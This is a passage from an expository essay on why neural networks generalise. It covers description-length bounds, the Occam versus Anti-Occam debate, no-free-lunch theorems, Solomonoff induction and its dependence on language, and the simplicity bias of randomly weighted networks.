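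For large networks, this is enough only if the region is extremely flat. If each of ten million weights could vary independently over half of its range, the description would still need one bit per weight, and the bound on the gap would be above 800 percentage points. A 10,000-bit description allows an average of a thousandth of a bit per weight. For example, a thousand weights could use ten bits each if the others could take any value. The bound also applies to the average over the region, not to the particular network that training produced.

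### What the bound requires and leaves open

The code must be fixed before the data are seen. Otherwise, a learner could memorise 50,000 examples, assign the resulting function a 1-bit codeword and claim a gap of at most 0.6 percentage points. The proof rules this out because a different training set would have led to a different function, which would also need a 1-bit codeword, and a prefix code can have at most two 1-bit codewords.

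The rule also forbids trying several compression schemes on a trained network and reporting the one that works best, unless the description identifies the scheme. Identifying one of 1,024 schemes adds ten bits to the description's length.

The probability 1 − δ is over random draws of the training set. The guarantee is that the procedure rarely fails, which, as Sterkenburg points out, is not quite a statement about the particular function it has returned. Concluding that this function is probably good requires a further step, such as assuming that the training set was not an exceptional draw.

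The theorem holds for any prefix code, so description length need not be measured by Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher could write a code that gives jagged functions short descriptions, and the bound would still hold.

Kolmogorov complexity, K, has the advantage that, as in the invariance theorem, it exceeds the length in any computable code by at most a constant c. A bound based on K is therefore never much worse than one based on that code, as long as c is small compared with the number of examples. But with 50,000 examples and a perfect fit, a c of 10,000 bits adds 14 percentage points to the bound, so the choice of language matters. Nobody can compute K, but this is less of a problem because any actual description gives a valid bound under its own code.

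The theorem also does not guarantee a low training error, so it protects against overfitting but not against underfitting, which means fitting even the training data badly. For example, the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b in arithmetic modulo 19 need only about 8.5 bits each. But if the true function is x, then for most samples of three or more points, none of the 361 fits every point. The bound still holds in that case, but it limits the gap between a high training error and a high test error. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, we can provably prevent either overfitting or underfitting without assumptions about the problem, but not both.

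### Herrmann's objection

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues does not support Occam's razor, because the proof uses only the number of functions the learner considers. He defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers the same number of functions but takes the most complex ones. He proves a very similar theorem for it, which would justify preferring complex functions if the original theorem justified preferring simple ones.

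The bound derived above depends on the length of a function's codeword, not on how simple the function is. Suppose we rank the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs by Lempel-Ziv complexity. We could give 20-bit codewords either to the simplest million or so or to the most complex million or so. Under either code, any function that has a 20-bit codeword and fits the data gets the same guarantee.

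Judea Pearl had made this point in 1978, in work that Blumer and colleagues built on. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: The Core Argument*, quotes Pearl's remark that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", since any other set of the same size would have given identical results. Requiring short descriptions keeps a set of functions small, but a small set can also contain functions with long descriptions. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory can justify choosing a simple class, meaning one with low capacity, but not preferring simple individual functions.

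Cosma Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) gives an example with enormous programs. Shalizi lists all classification rules in order and keeps only those whose position is m^(m^m) for a prime number m no larger than n, the number of examples. For n = 1,000 there are 168 such rules. If one of them classifies all 1,000 examples correctly, its error is below 1%, with a failure probability of at most 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7%. Yet most of the positions are so large that the rules must be extremely long when written as programs.

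These rules are simple by Kolmogorov's measure, however, because "the rule at position m^(m^m) for m = 997" is a short description. We can describe any function in a list by describing the list and giving the function's place in it. If a list contains 1,000 functions, each with a complexity of a million bits, giving the place takes about ten bits, so describing the list must take nearly a million. Shalizi is also right that a random set of rules would work as well as his primes, but the learner would need to have that set before seeing the data.

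This is consistent with Herrmann, since the theorem permits any list fixed in advance. But it shows that a small class of truly complex functions requires a lot of information from outside the training data. A learner without that information can still start with short descriptions in whatever language it has.

A learner needs a small set of functions that contains the target or something close to it. Herrmann argues that this requires an unstated assumption, that the functions in each space are sufficiently similar to one another, and that the explanation depends mostly on this assumption. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an Occam algorithm doesn't need the assumption, because it always permits descriptions at least as long as the target's. If the target's length is unknown, the learner can raise the limit step by step until it reaches that length.

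The formula requires far more examples for an Anti-Occam learner, which starts with the most complex functions, because most functions are complex. Suppose the target is a Boolean function of 20 inputs with a 100-bit description, the permitted error is 10%, and δ is again 0.05. Fewer than 2^101 functions have descriptions of up to 100 bits, so about 730 examples are enough for a learner that starts with the simplest functions. The Anti-Occam learner has to include nearly all 2^1,048,576 functions before it reaches the target. The same formula then gives more than seven million examples, although only about a million different inputs exist.

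The comparison depends on the target being simple. For a typical function of 20 inputs, which has a complexity of about a million bits, the Occam learner would need just as many examples.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis also make a weaker objection, that Anti-Occam algorithms are ill-defined because a function can have infinitely many descriptions and therefore no longest one. Shalizi replies that the algorithms are well defined but depend on how one represents the functions, as Occam algorithms do.

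Herrmann also complains that the theorem proves the less interesting direction. It shows that a class with an Occam algorithm is learnable, but not that a learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which a function can be modified by a list of exceptions, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) extended their analysis in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not regard the converse as evidence for Occam's razor, because it shows only that such a class has an Occam algorithm, not that the algorithm does better than other learners.

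They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but they defend preferring simpler hypotheses as a practical way to organise a search. They argue that the main question for neural networks is about the world: "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

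## Why prefer simplicity, and in which language

The description-length bound holds for any code fixed in advance, so it gives no reason to favour simple functions. A counting argument shows that the training data give no reason either.

### No free lunch

In the earlier example in arithmetic modulo 19, an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland ask where the function takes 0. The function has 19 inputs, with 19 possible values at each. The three observations fix three values and leave 16 open, so 19^16 functions still fit, or about 288 quintillion. If we also fix where the function takes 0, 15 values stay open, whichever value we choose. So 19^15 of the fitting functions take 0 to 0, and the same number take it to each of the other 18 values.

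A learner sees the same three observations whichever of these functions is true, so it makes the same prediction in every case. That prediction is right for one function in 19, whatever method the learner uses. In general, if a function assigns one of k possible values to each of n inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit m observations, and k^(n−m−1) of them agree with any given prediction at a new input.

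This is a no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states it in terms of probability. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, which is 18/19 here. David Wolpert published a more general version in 1996.

Testing on held-out data does not help. Suppose we set aside five more observations and draw fitting functions at random until one gets all five right, which takes about 2.5 million draws on average. The function we end up with is still random on the remaining 11 inputs, so it is right on each with probability 1/19.

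The theorem is compatible with the description-length bound, which limits only the gap between training and test error. When labels are random, functions with short descriptions already do badly on the training data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, prove a version that makes this explicit. A classifier that gives each label a probability p can also compress the labels, using about log2(1/p) bits for each. Random labels almost never compress, so no classifier with a short description can predict them well. For n random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

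training loss ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(h) + 2 log2 K(h) + log2(1/δ) + c),

where the loss is the average of ln(1/p) over the labels and c is a small constant that depends on the language. With 50,000 random labels from ten classes, guessing has a loss of 2.30. A classifier with a 10,000-bit description cannot get below about 2.16, even on the examples it trained on.

### Learning from past problems

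Ebtekar and colleagues argue that having often met simple functions before gives us no reason to expect more of them, because the same count applies to a series of problems. Suppose each problem in the series ends by revealing a complete function on the 19 inputs. There are 19^19 such functions, about 2 × 10^24, and we can number them. The series is then a function from each problem's position to the number of its solution. By the same count, after any number of solved problems, each of the 2 × 10^24 functions comes next in equally many of the possible continuations, so even after a thousand straight lines in a row, the next function would be as uncertain as the first.

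The same argument applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. If the original population contained all functions equally, one creature in 6,859 is left after the numbers 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, a new number arrives and one survivor in 19 gets it right, the same share as on the first day, so selection hasn't made the survivors any better at handling new numbers.

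The result is different if the original population was uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that it was uneven in nature, because molecules can form simple computing mechanisms, which would make functions with small circuits common from the start. Selection can build on this preference for small circuits but could not have created it.

The theorems therefore show that learning depends on treating some functions as more likely than others before any data arrive, not that learning is impossible. Their assumption that all functions are equally likely also has strange consequences. Goldblum and colleagues point out that someone who considers all sequences equally likely must still give the next symbol an even chance of being 0 after a million 1s in a row.

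### Solomonoff's mixture predictor

Solomonoff proposed including every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. We can measure what this achieves on the task of predicting a sequence of bits one at a time. Before each bit, a predictor states a probability for 0 and for 1. If it gave probability p to the bit that came, its loss on that bit is log2(1/p). The loss is almost 0 for a confident correct prediction, 1 bit for an even guess, and 6.6 bits if the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of 1%.

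The probability ν(x) that a predictor assigns to a whole sequence x is the product of its probabilities for the individual bits. Its total loss is therefore L(ν, x) = log2(1/ν(x)).

Now take a list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, … and give each a positive weight w_i, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The mixture predictor assigns to each sequence the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x).

After every bit, we multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights, so predictors that do badly soon have little influence.

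No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term w_i ν_i(x). Taking logarithms gives

L(ξ, x) ≤ L(ν_i, x) + log2(1/w_i).

The difference between the two losses is the mixture's regret against predictor i, and it never exceeds log2(1/w_i), however long the sequence. With a million equally weighted predictors, the regret is at most 20 bits. If the best of them has a loss of 500 bits on a sequence of length 10,000, the mixture's loss is at most 520 bits. The bound holds for any sequence, even one an opponent chooses to make the mixture predict badly.

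Solomonoff's mixture uses all the programs of a universal computer as predictors and gives a program of ℓ bits weight 2^−ℓ. Its regret against any program is then at most that program's length in bits. Equivalently, the probability the mixture gives to x, written M(x), is the chance that the computer's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program.

Suppose a 2,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π. As a predictor it has no loss on that sequence, so the mixture's total loss over the infinite sequence is at most 2,000 bits. If we always guess the bit to which the mixture gives the higher probability, each wrong guess means that the actual bit had a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to the loss. We therefore make at most 2,000 wrong guesses in total.

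The same quantity, the logarithm of 1 over the prior weight, appears in the description-length bound. There it limits the gap between the error rates on training examples and on new ones, provided the examples are drawn independently from one source. The regret bound needs no such assumption, but it only compares predictors with each other. If the sequence is a record of fair coin tosses, every predictor does badly, including those with small regret.

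The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, so averaged over all sequences of n bits, no predictor has a loss below n bits, which is the loss from guessing 50:50 on every bit. The mixture does slightly worse than guessing on most sequences and much better on a few. A short program can guess 50:50 on every bit, so the mixture's loss exceeds n by at most that program's length. On the rare sequences that a short program can print, the mixture's loss is only a small fraction of n.

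No computer can run this predictor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor and choosing that bit each time. The predictor loses at least 1 bit on every prediction, so its regret against that program grows without limit. A predictor with bounded regret against all programs therefore cannot be a program.

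Sterkenburg also objects that the regret bound does not support Occam's razor. Its proof only needs every predictor to have some positive weight, whether or not simpler ones have more. Mixing the same predictors with any computable positive weights gives a predictor that one could also obtain by feeding coin tosses to some universal computer. The weights cannot all be equal, since an infinite list with a total weight of 1 can contain at most a thousand predictors with weights above a thousandth, but the mathematics does not determine which predictors those should be.

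### Evidence that real data are simple

If we cannot justify a preference for simplicity mathematically, perhaps we can justify it empirically. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data sets have much lower complexity than the random ones in no-free-lunch theorems, and that neural networks are also biased towards low complexity across very different kinds of data.

They first compressed two large data sets with bzip2, a standard compression program, and counted the decompressor as part of the compressed size. A collection of Amazon reviews came to 393.2 megabytes, or 836.7 megabytes when they shuffled the data at random before compressing. Shuffling keeps the symbols but destroys their order, so more than half of the shuffled size was due to lost order. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes, a proportionally much smaller difference.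 These sizes are only upper limits on complexity, and a better compressor would probably find more structure.

Explaining generalisation requires a short rule that maps inputs to labels, not just compressible inputs. Goldblum and colleagues tested for such a rule by using trained networks to compress the labels. The full message contains the network, the program that decodes it and corrections for the network's errors. To shorten the network's description, they trained it along only 250 to 5,000 random directions in weight space and then rounded the result. The decoding program took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, while writing out the CIFAR-10 labels directly takes 166,000 bits. The full message was much shorter than the direct encoding for the image labels and for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

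They then applied networks designed for photographs to tables of data, such as those used to predict clicks on adverts or airline delays. Each column of a table became one pixel of an image. Convolutional networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, and the description-length bound came close to their measured test error. This is good evidence that many unrelated data sets have labels with short descriptions in the same language. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers ensured short descriptions by restricting the directions in which the weights could move.

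They had GPT-2 models, some of them untrained, generate sequences of 100 bits, and measured the complexity of each sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. The table gives the average over 100,000 sequences from each source.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bits | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 with random weights, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
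| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium, trained | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between random weights and random bits is statistically certain but less than half a unit. Nearly all of the trained models' preference for repetition came from training on text. Random weights had a clearer effect on sequences of only ten bits, where simple sequences were exponentially more frequent than complex ones. The complexity measure detects no pattern except repetition.

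A further test used GPT-3, a trained model, and number sequences produced by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller ones did. But people write simple sequences more often than complicated ones, so the model may have learned this preference from its training text.

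Goldblum and colleagues argue that a single learner can work well on different kinds of problem, although people often take no free lunch to mean that each kind needs its own specially designed learner. They combined the outputs of a small image network, GoogLeNet, with those of a larger one, ViT, and penalised reliance on the larger one. On CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet classified 93.84% of images correctly and ViT 72.02%. On ImageNet, which has far more images, ViT scored 81.07% and GoogLeNet 69.78%. The combination matched the better network on both, with 93.86% on CIFAR-10 and 81.09% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 71.99%, below the 75.16% that GoogLeNet achieved alone.

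### Whether past success is a justification

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but they object to using them as an answer to no free lunch. The findings show that past data sets were simple. To conclude that the next one will be simple too, we must assume that the future resembles the past, which is the kind of inference that needed justifying. In their counting argument, the data sets studied so far are the problems already solved, and all continuations remain possible. David Hume made the same point about induction in general in 1748.

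The objection matters less for explaining why networks generalise than for justifying trust in them. If the labels of CIFAR-10 have a short description and the network finds it, this explains the network's success on CIFAR-10 test images, whatever the next data set is like. Goldblum and colleagues accept that they cannot prove anything about data sets in general. But Ebtekar and colleagues also ask what "low complexity" is relative to, and that question affects the explanation too.

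### Any preference is simplicity in some language

We can turn any prior into a code by giving each object with prior probability P a codeword of log2(1/P) bits, rounded up. The objects that the prior favours then have the shortest descriptions, even if they are highly irregular functions. Every prior is therefore a preference for simplicity in some language, and the claim that a learner prefers simple functions has no content until we specify the language.

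Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the problem with a run of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros followed by ones, because the latter needs a counter. But another universal language could have a basic instruction for ten zeros followed by ones, and need a longer program to print only zeros. Suppose that in each language the shorter program takes 100 bits and the longer one 130. If we compare only these two programs, which both fit the ten zeros, Solomonoff's weights make the next digit 2^30 (about a billion) times more likely to be a zero than a one in Python, and the reverse in the other language.

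The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. We cannot prefer "green" merely because its definition is shorter, since in a language where "grue" is a basic word, "green" needs the longer definition.

The usual reply is that, by the invariance theorem, changing the language changes complexities by at most a constant. A bad choice of language therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total prediction loss, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if a computer's shortest program is longer than m bits, Solomonoff's bound does not rule out the first m predictions all being wrong.

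A construction they use shows how easily this can happen. Mix any universal prior ξ with any computable predictor ρ, giving ρ nearly all of the weight:

ξ′ = (1 − 2^−1000) ρ + 2^−1000 ξ.

Let ρ be a predictor that gives every bit a probability of 1/2, and let ξ′ be a new prior that puts almost all its weight on ρ and multiplies each weight in ξ by 2^-1000. The new prior is still universal, because it contains everything that ξ contains. On a run of zeros, ξ′ predicts about 50:50 for roughly the first 1,000 bits, until ρ has lost enough weight for the rest of the mixture to take over. Replacing 1,000 by a billion delays learning by about a billion bits, and the regret bound still holds. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no finite-time guarantee can be independent of the machine, although the method succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine.

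Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such a mixture to choose actions and whose performance a bad prior can permanently harm. They construct a prior that gives high probability to a world where any departure from a given policy permanently ends all reward. AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never learns that departing would not have ended the reward. By contrast, a sequence predictor sees every outcome whatever it predicted, so it eventually corrects its mistakes.

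The choice of language would be less arbitrary if one universal computer were more natural than the others. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for one by defining a random process that moves from one computer to another, where a move is more likely if the first can simulate the second with a short program. The process has no stationary distribution, which would have given each computer a natural weight. Another idea is to accept only computers that can simulate, and be simulated by, some reference computer using short programs. Leike and Hutter reply that one then has to choose the reference computer.

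### Why convergence does not help a real learner

Defenders of Solomonoff's method can also argue that the predictions of different universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, because each prior contains the others with positive weight. Sterkenburg notes that this is weaker than it sounds, because for any two universal priors there are still some sequences on which their predictions never converge.

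Neth argues that Solomonoff's method cannot be both usable in practice and independent of the language in the long run. The convergence theorem applies to universal priors, which nobody can compute. We can compute approximations, for instance by running only a limited number of programs for a limited time, but two such approximations may never converge, since each can leave out predictors that the other includes. A neural network is a computable learner, so if it approximates Solomonoff's method, its dependence on the language is permanent.

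Sterkenburg goes further, arguing that such claims are empty as they stand. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal computer and a limit on running time under which the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. He applies this argument to the work of Mingard and colleagues, who compared the network's prior P(f) with a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. He finds the match interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use in presenting Lempel-Ziv as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. He thinks Lempel-Ziv identifies one inductive bias, and that the next step is to learn which kinds of data suit that bias.

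This criticism does not affect the empirical part of the explanation. Once researchers have named a complexity measure, it is a factual question whether random networks favour functions that are simple by that measure, and whether real labels are simple by it too. But researchers can no longer assume that algorithmic information theory has already shown this measure to be the right one.

### Simplicity relative to accessible information

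Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language, and they let the learner's situation determine that language. They build on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who proposed judging a method only against methods we could actually use. A predictor with next year's sports results written into its code would beat ours, but we have no way to obtain it now, so its success is no reason to change our method.

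A piece of information is called accessible if a short string is enough to point to it. The full text of *Hamlet* identifies the play, but it is a long string. Someone with an internet connection can use a one-line download command instead, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. Everything a learner can look up this way makes up its information vantage point. Formally, this is a universal computer U that can read from a fixed store of data q, which might be a copy of the World Wide Web. If q contains a Python interpreter, a short pointer makes Python available, so the initial choice of U matters little.

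Solomonoff's predictor now becomes M^q. The probability it gives to a sequence x is the chance that U, running coin tosses as its program and free to consult q, prints something that begins with x. If we also let U consult another string p, we get M^(p,q). The information that p holds about x, beyond what q already provides, is the number of bits of loss that access to p saves:

MI^q(p : x) = log2( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

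The main theorem compares M^q with an arbitrary predictor μ_p whose code is p. For every sequence x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. In words, a rival can beat M^q on some data only by as many bits as its code contains about those data beyond what the learner could already look up.

The proof starts with a computer that can read p. It can run μ_p with a short program, so the mixture M^p contains μ_p with a fixed weight, and the loss of M^p is at most a constant higher than that of μ_p. A computer that can read both p and q can ignore q, so the loss of M^(p,q) is at most a constant higher than that of M^p. The regret of M^q against μ_p is therefore at most its regret against M^(p,q) plus a constant, and the regret against M^(p,q) is MI^q(p : x) by definition.

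This bound is more informative than the one based on code length. Suppose a rival predictor's code includes ten million random 32-bit numbers, drawn without regard to the data. Under the code-length bound, the rival could beat the mixture by 320 million bits. But the random numbers almost certainly hold next to no information about the data, so the new bound is small. The difference matters for neural networks because their random starting weights make an exact description long without containing any information about the task.

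A learner also cannot easily invent a better rival to M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if an r-bit program with access to q and coin tosses writes p, then p contains on average at most r bits of additional information about x, plus a constant. So an engineer who adds 1,000 bits of new code to what is already accessible should not expect to beat M^q by much more than 1,000 bits.

In the arithmetic example, we can easily write a program that settles on the function x after the first observation. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits all three observations equally well, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that we have no accessible way to single it out before seeing all three, because a program that did so would have to contain equivalent information, about 13 bits for three values with 19 possibilities each. A learner with different stored data might find the cubic easier to single out, and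 the theorem would support its preference just as well.

The theorem guarantees that nothing accessible would have predicted much better than M^q. As Ebtekar and colleagues say, it does not guarantee that M^q will predict correctly. Nor does it prove that the world is simple, or that a learner's background information is a good guide to it.

Keeping past data in q also differs from learning from them. Suppose q consists of a million zeros and a new sequence begins. M^q must give a first bit of 1 at least some fixed probability, however many zeros q contains, because "always 1" is a short program and the theorem's guarantee covers every short program on the new sequence alone. If the same zeros were instead the start of one long sequence, a predictor that learned from them would assign a probability close to 1 to another zero.

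The guarantee also depends on using logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by assigning probabilities near 1/2. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence, and both are very short programs, so the guarantee fails for this kind of loss. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, since constructing it requires the incomputable M^q itself.

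The theorem is about M^q, which no network computes, even with unlimited training time. Applying it to a real network would require showing that the network's predictions come close to those of M^q for some particular q, and nobody has specified that q. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could be common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights themselves for a pretrained one. They cite a proof that random weights in wide networks favour functions that much narrower networks can also compute, but they leave open whether this preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

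## Why randomly chosen weights favour simple functions

A universal computer running a program chosen by coin tosses prints simple strings far more often than complex ones. A neural network is much more limited, but it also maps a random input (its weights) to an output (the function it computes). The argument that random networks favour simple functions rests on a weaker form of this theorem about universal computers, one that applies to ordinary maps from inputs to outputs.

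### The coding theorem

Let P(x) be the probability that a universal computer fed with coin tosses prints the string x and then stops. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved the coding theorem, which determines P(x) up to a constant factor:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c depends on the computer but not on x. If one string's shortest program is 20 bits shorter than another's, the first string is about a million times more likely to appear, give or take that factor.

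The lower limit follows from the definition of K, since coin tosses produce the shortest program for x with probability 2^(−K(x)). The upper limit is harder to prove, because many longer programs may also print x, and their probabilities add up. The proof turns probabilities into code lengths. We run all programs side by side and keep a running total, for each string, of the probabilities of the programs that print it. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of two, 2^(−k), we give x a codeword of k + 1 bits. The codewords for x add at most P(x) to the Kraft sum, so the codewords of all strings fit into one prefix code. The shortest codeword for x has at most log2(1/P(x)) + 2 bits, so every string with a high probability has a short description.

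### A bound for ordinary maps

Most maps in science, including neural networks, are not universal computers. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version of the coding theorem that covers these maps.

Take a map with a finite number of inputs and choose the input at random. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, count how often each output appears, and build a prefix code from the counts. In that code, an output x with probability P(x) gets a codeword of about log2(1/P(x)) + 1 bits. The map and the codeword together describe x, so K(x) is at most K(map) + log2(1/P(x)) plus a constant. Rearranging gives

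P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(map) + c).

A simple map cannot give a complex output a high probability. Suppose the map takes 1,000 bits to describe and produces some output once in a million tries. We can specify that output by describing the map and adding a codeword of about 21 bits, so the output's complexity cannot be much more than 1,021 bits. By the same reasoning, an output with a complexity of a million bits has a probability of at most about 2^(−999,000).

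For a neural network, the relevant map is the parameter-function map. A short program can describe this map however many weights the network has. The weights of a trained network may hold millions of bits of information, but they do not add to the map's complexity.

Dingle and colleagues show that a complex map can be heavily biased without favouring simple outputs. They filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by strings of 32 bits, and turned each resulting number into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because the random entries of the matrix determined which outputs were common. When they instead built each matrix from shifted copies of a single row, the map favoured simple outputs only if that row was simple.

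To apply the bound, one has to replace K with a complexity proxy K̃. In the notation used for networks, the bound becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The constant a converts the units of the proxy into bits. Dingle and colleagues estimate it by dividing log2 of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of K̃. The bound for the most complex outputs then falls to the probability each output would have in a uniform draw. The constant b absorbs the unknown constants in the derivation and moves the whole bound up or down. Without any data, the best guess for b is 0, and a small sample is usually enough to improve that guess.

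The bound worked well on several real maps. One takes an RNA sequence of 55 letters to the shape the molecule folds into, and another takes the 15 parameters of a model of the body's daily rhythm to a curve of concentrations over time. In both, the probability of an output fell steeply as its complexity rose, roughly along the predicted line.

The derivation is informative only when K(map) is much smaller than the complexity of the outputs. A program that simulates a neural network is probably thousands of bits long, while a Boolean function of seven inputs can be written in only 128 bits. Taken literally, the theorem therefore gives no information about the seven-input networks used in most of the experiments. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds well beyond the range where they can prove it, but for small networks the evidence has to come from experiments.

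### Why the bound is one-sided

The coding theorem also sets a lower limit on a string's probability, which guarantees that simple strings are common, but the bound for ordinary maps has no such limit. A universal computer can run any short program, so it prints a simple string whenever the coin tosses spell out a short program for it. An ordinary map may have few or no inputs that produce that string.

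Many maps produce outputs that are simple but rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes an abundance of them as a signature of simplicity bias. Their total probability is small, however. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so few produce such outputs. A randomly chosen input therefore usually gives an output close to the bound, although a randomly chosen output may be far below it.

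The bound rules out a strong bias towards complex outputs in a simple map, but it does not prove that a map is biased at all. As *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out, a map that gives every output the same probability also satisfies the bound, with the probabilities of simple outputs falling far below it. Whether networks are biased, and how strongly, has to be measured.

### Sampling random networks

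Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated a network's prior over functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They drew the weights at random up to 10^10 times for a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output.

The probabilities followed Zipf's law: the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The most common function therefore accounts for about 1% of all draws, compared with 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely. The formula fitted the data without any adjustable parameters. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. But 10^10 draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^−10, so the experiment covered only about eight of these orders, and the rest are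 an extrapolation.

Zipf's law describes how uneven the distribution is, but not which functions are common. The random matrices of Dingle and colleagues also produced a very uneven distribution. In the network, however, all the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity and were also simple by other measures, such as the length of their shortest logical formula. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

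Valle-Pérez and colleagues also expect that adding weights to a network that can already express every function will change the prior little, because neither Zipf's law nor the bound contains the number of weights. This would explain why enlarging a network doesn't necessarily make it overfit.

They looked for the same bias in a larger network, a four-layer convolutional network that classifies photographs. They drew random weights for it and recorded how it labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Counting how often each labelling appears isn't practical, so they calculated the probabilities from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of infinitely wide random networks. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label changes when the image is altered slightly. Labellings with a low ratio were much more probable.

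The prior also gives a guarantee on the error. Let P(U) be the probability that random weights fit all m training labels. If we draw weights at random until they fit, a PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected error ε of the result:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here log2(1/P(U)) is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels using the code that corresponds to the prior. Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated it for 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two. The table gives their results for the convolutional network and the code lengths that their bounds imply.

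| Data | Measured error | Bound | Implied code length of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | about 2,100 bits |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | about 2,800 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | about 9,600 bits |

Writing the labels out directly takes 10,000 bits. The prior therefore suits handwritten digits very well, but for the photographs in CIFAR-10 it saves only about 4% of those bits, and the guaranteed accuracy is barely better than guessing. The bounds also assume that training picks functions as random sampling would, and whether it does is a separate question.

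### Weakening the bias

These results do not show that a bias towards simplicity makes networks generalise, because nobody could switch the bias off and some other property of networks might have been the cause. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of their preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to vary the bias.

They used tanh units, which squeeze any number into the range from −1 to 1, and drew the weights from a bell curve with an adjustable width σ_w, measured relative to the size of the layer. When σ_w is large, a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In their supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out the extreme case of an infinitely wide and deep network with very large weights. Its answers to different inputs are unrelated, as if it tossed a coin for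 each, so every function has the same probability and the bias towards simple functions disappears. ReLU networks do not behave like this, because multiplying all their weights by the same positive number rescales the output without changing its sign (as long as the units have no constant terms).

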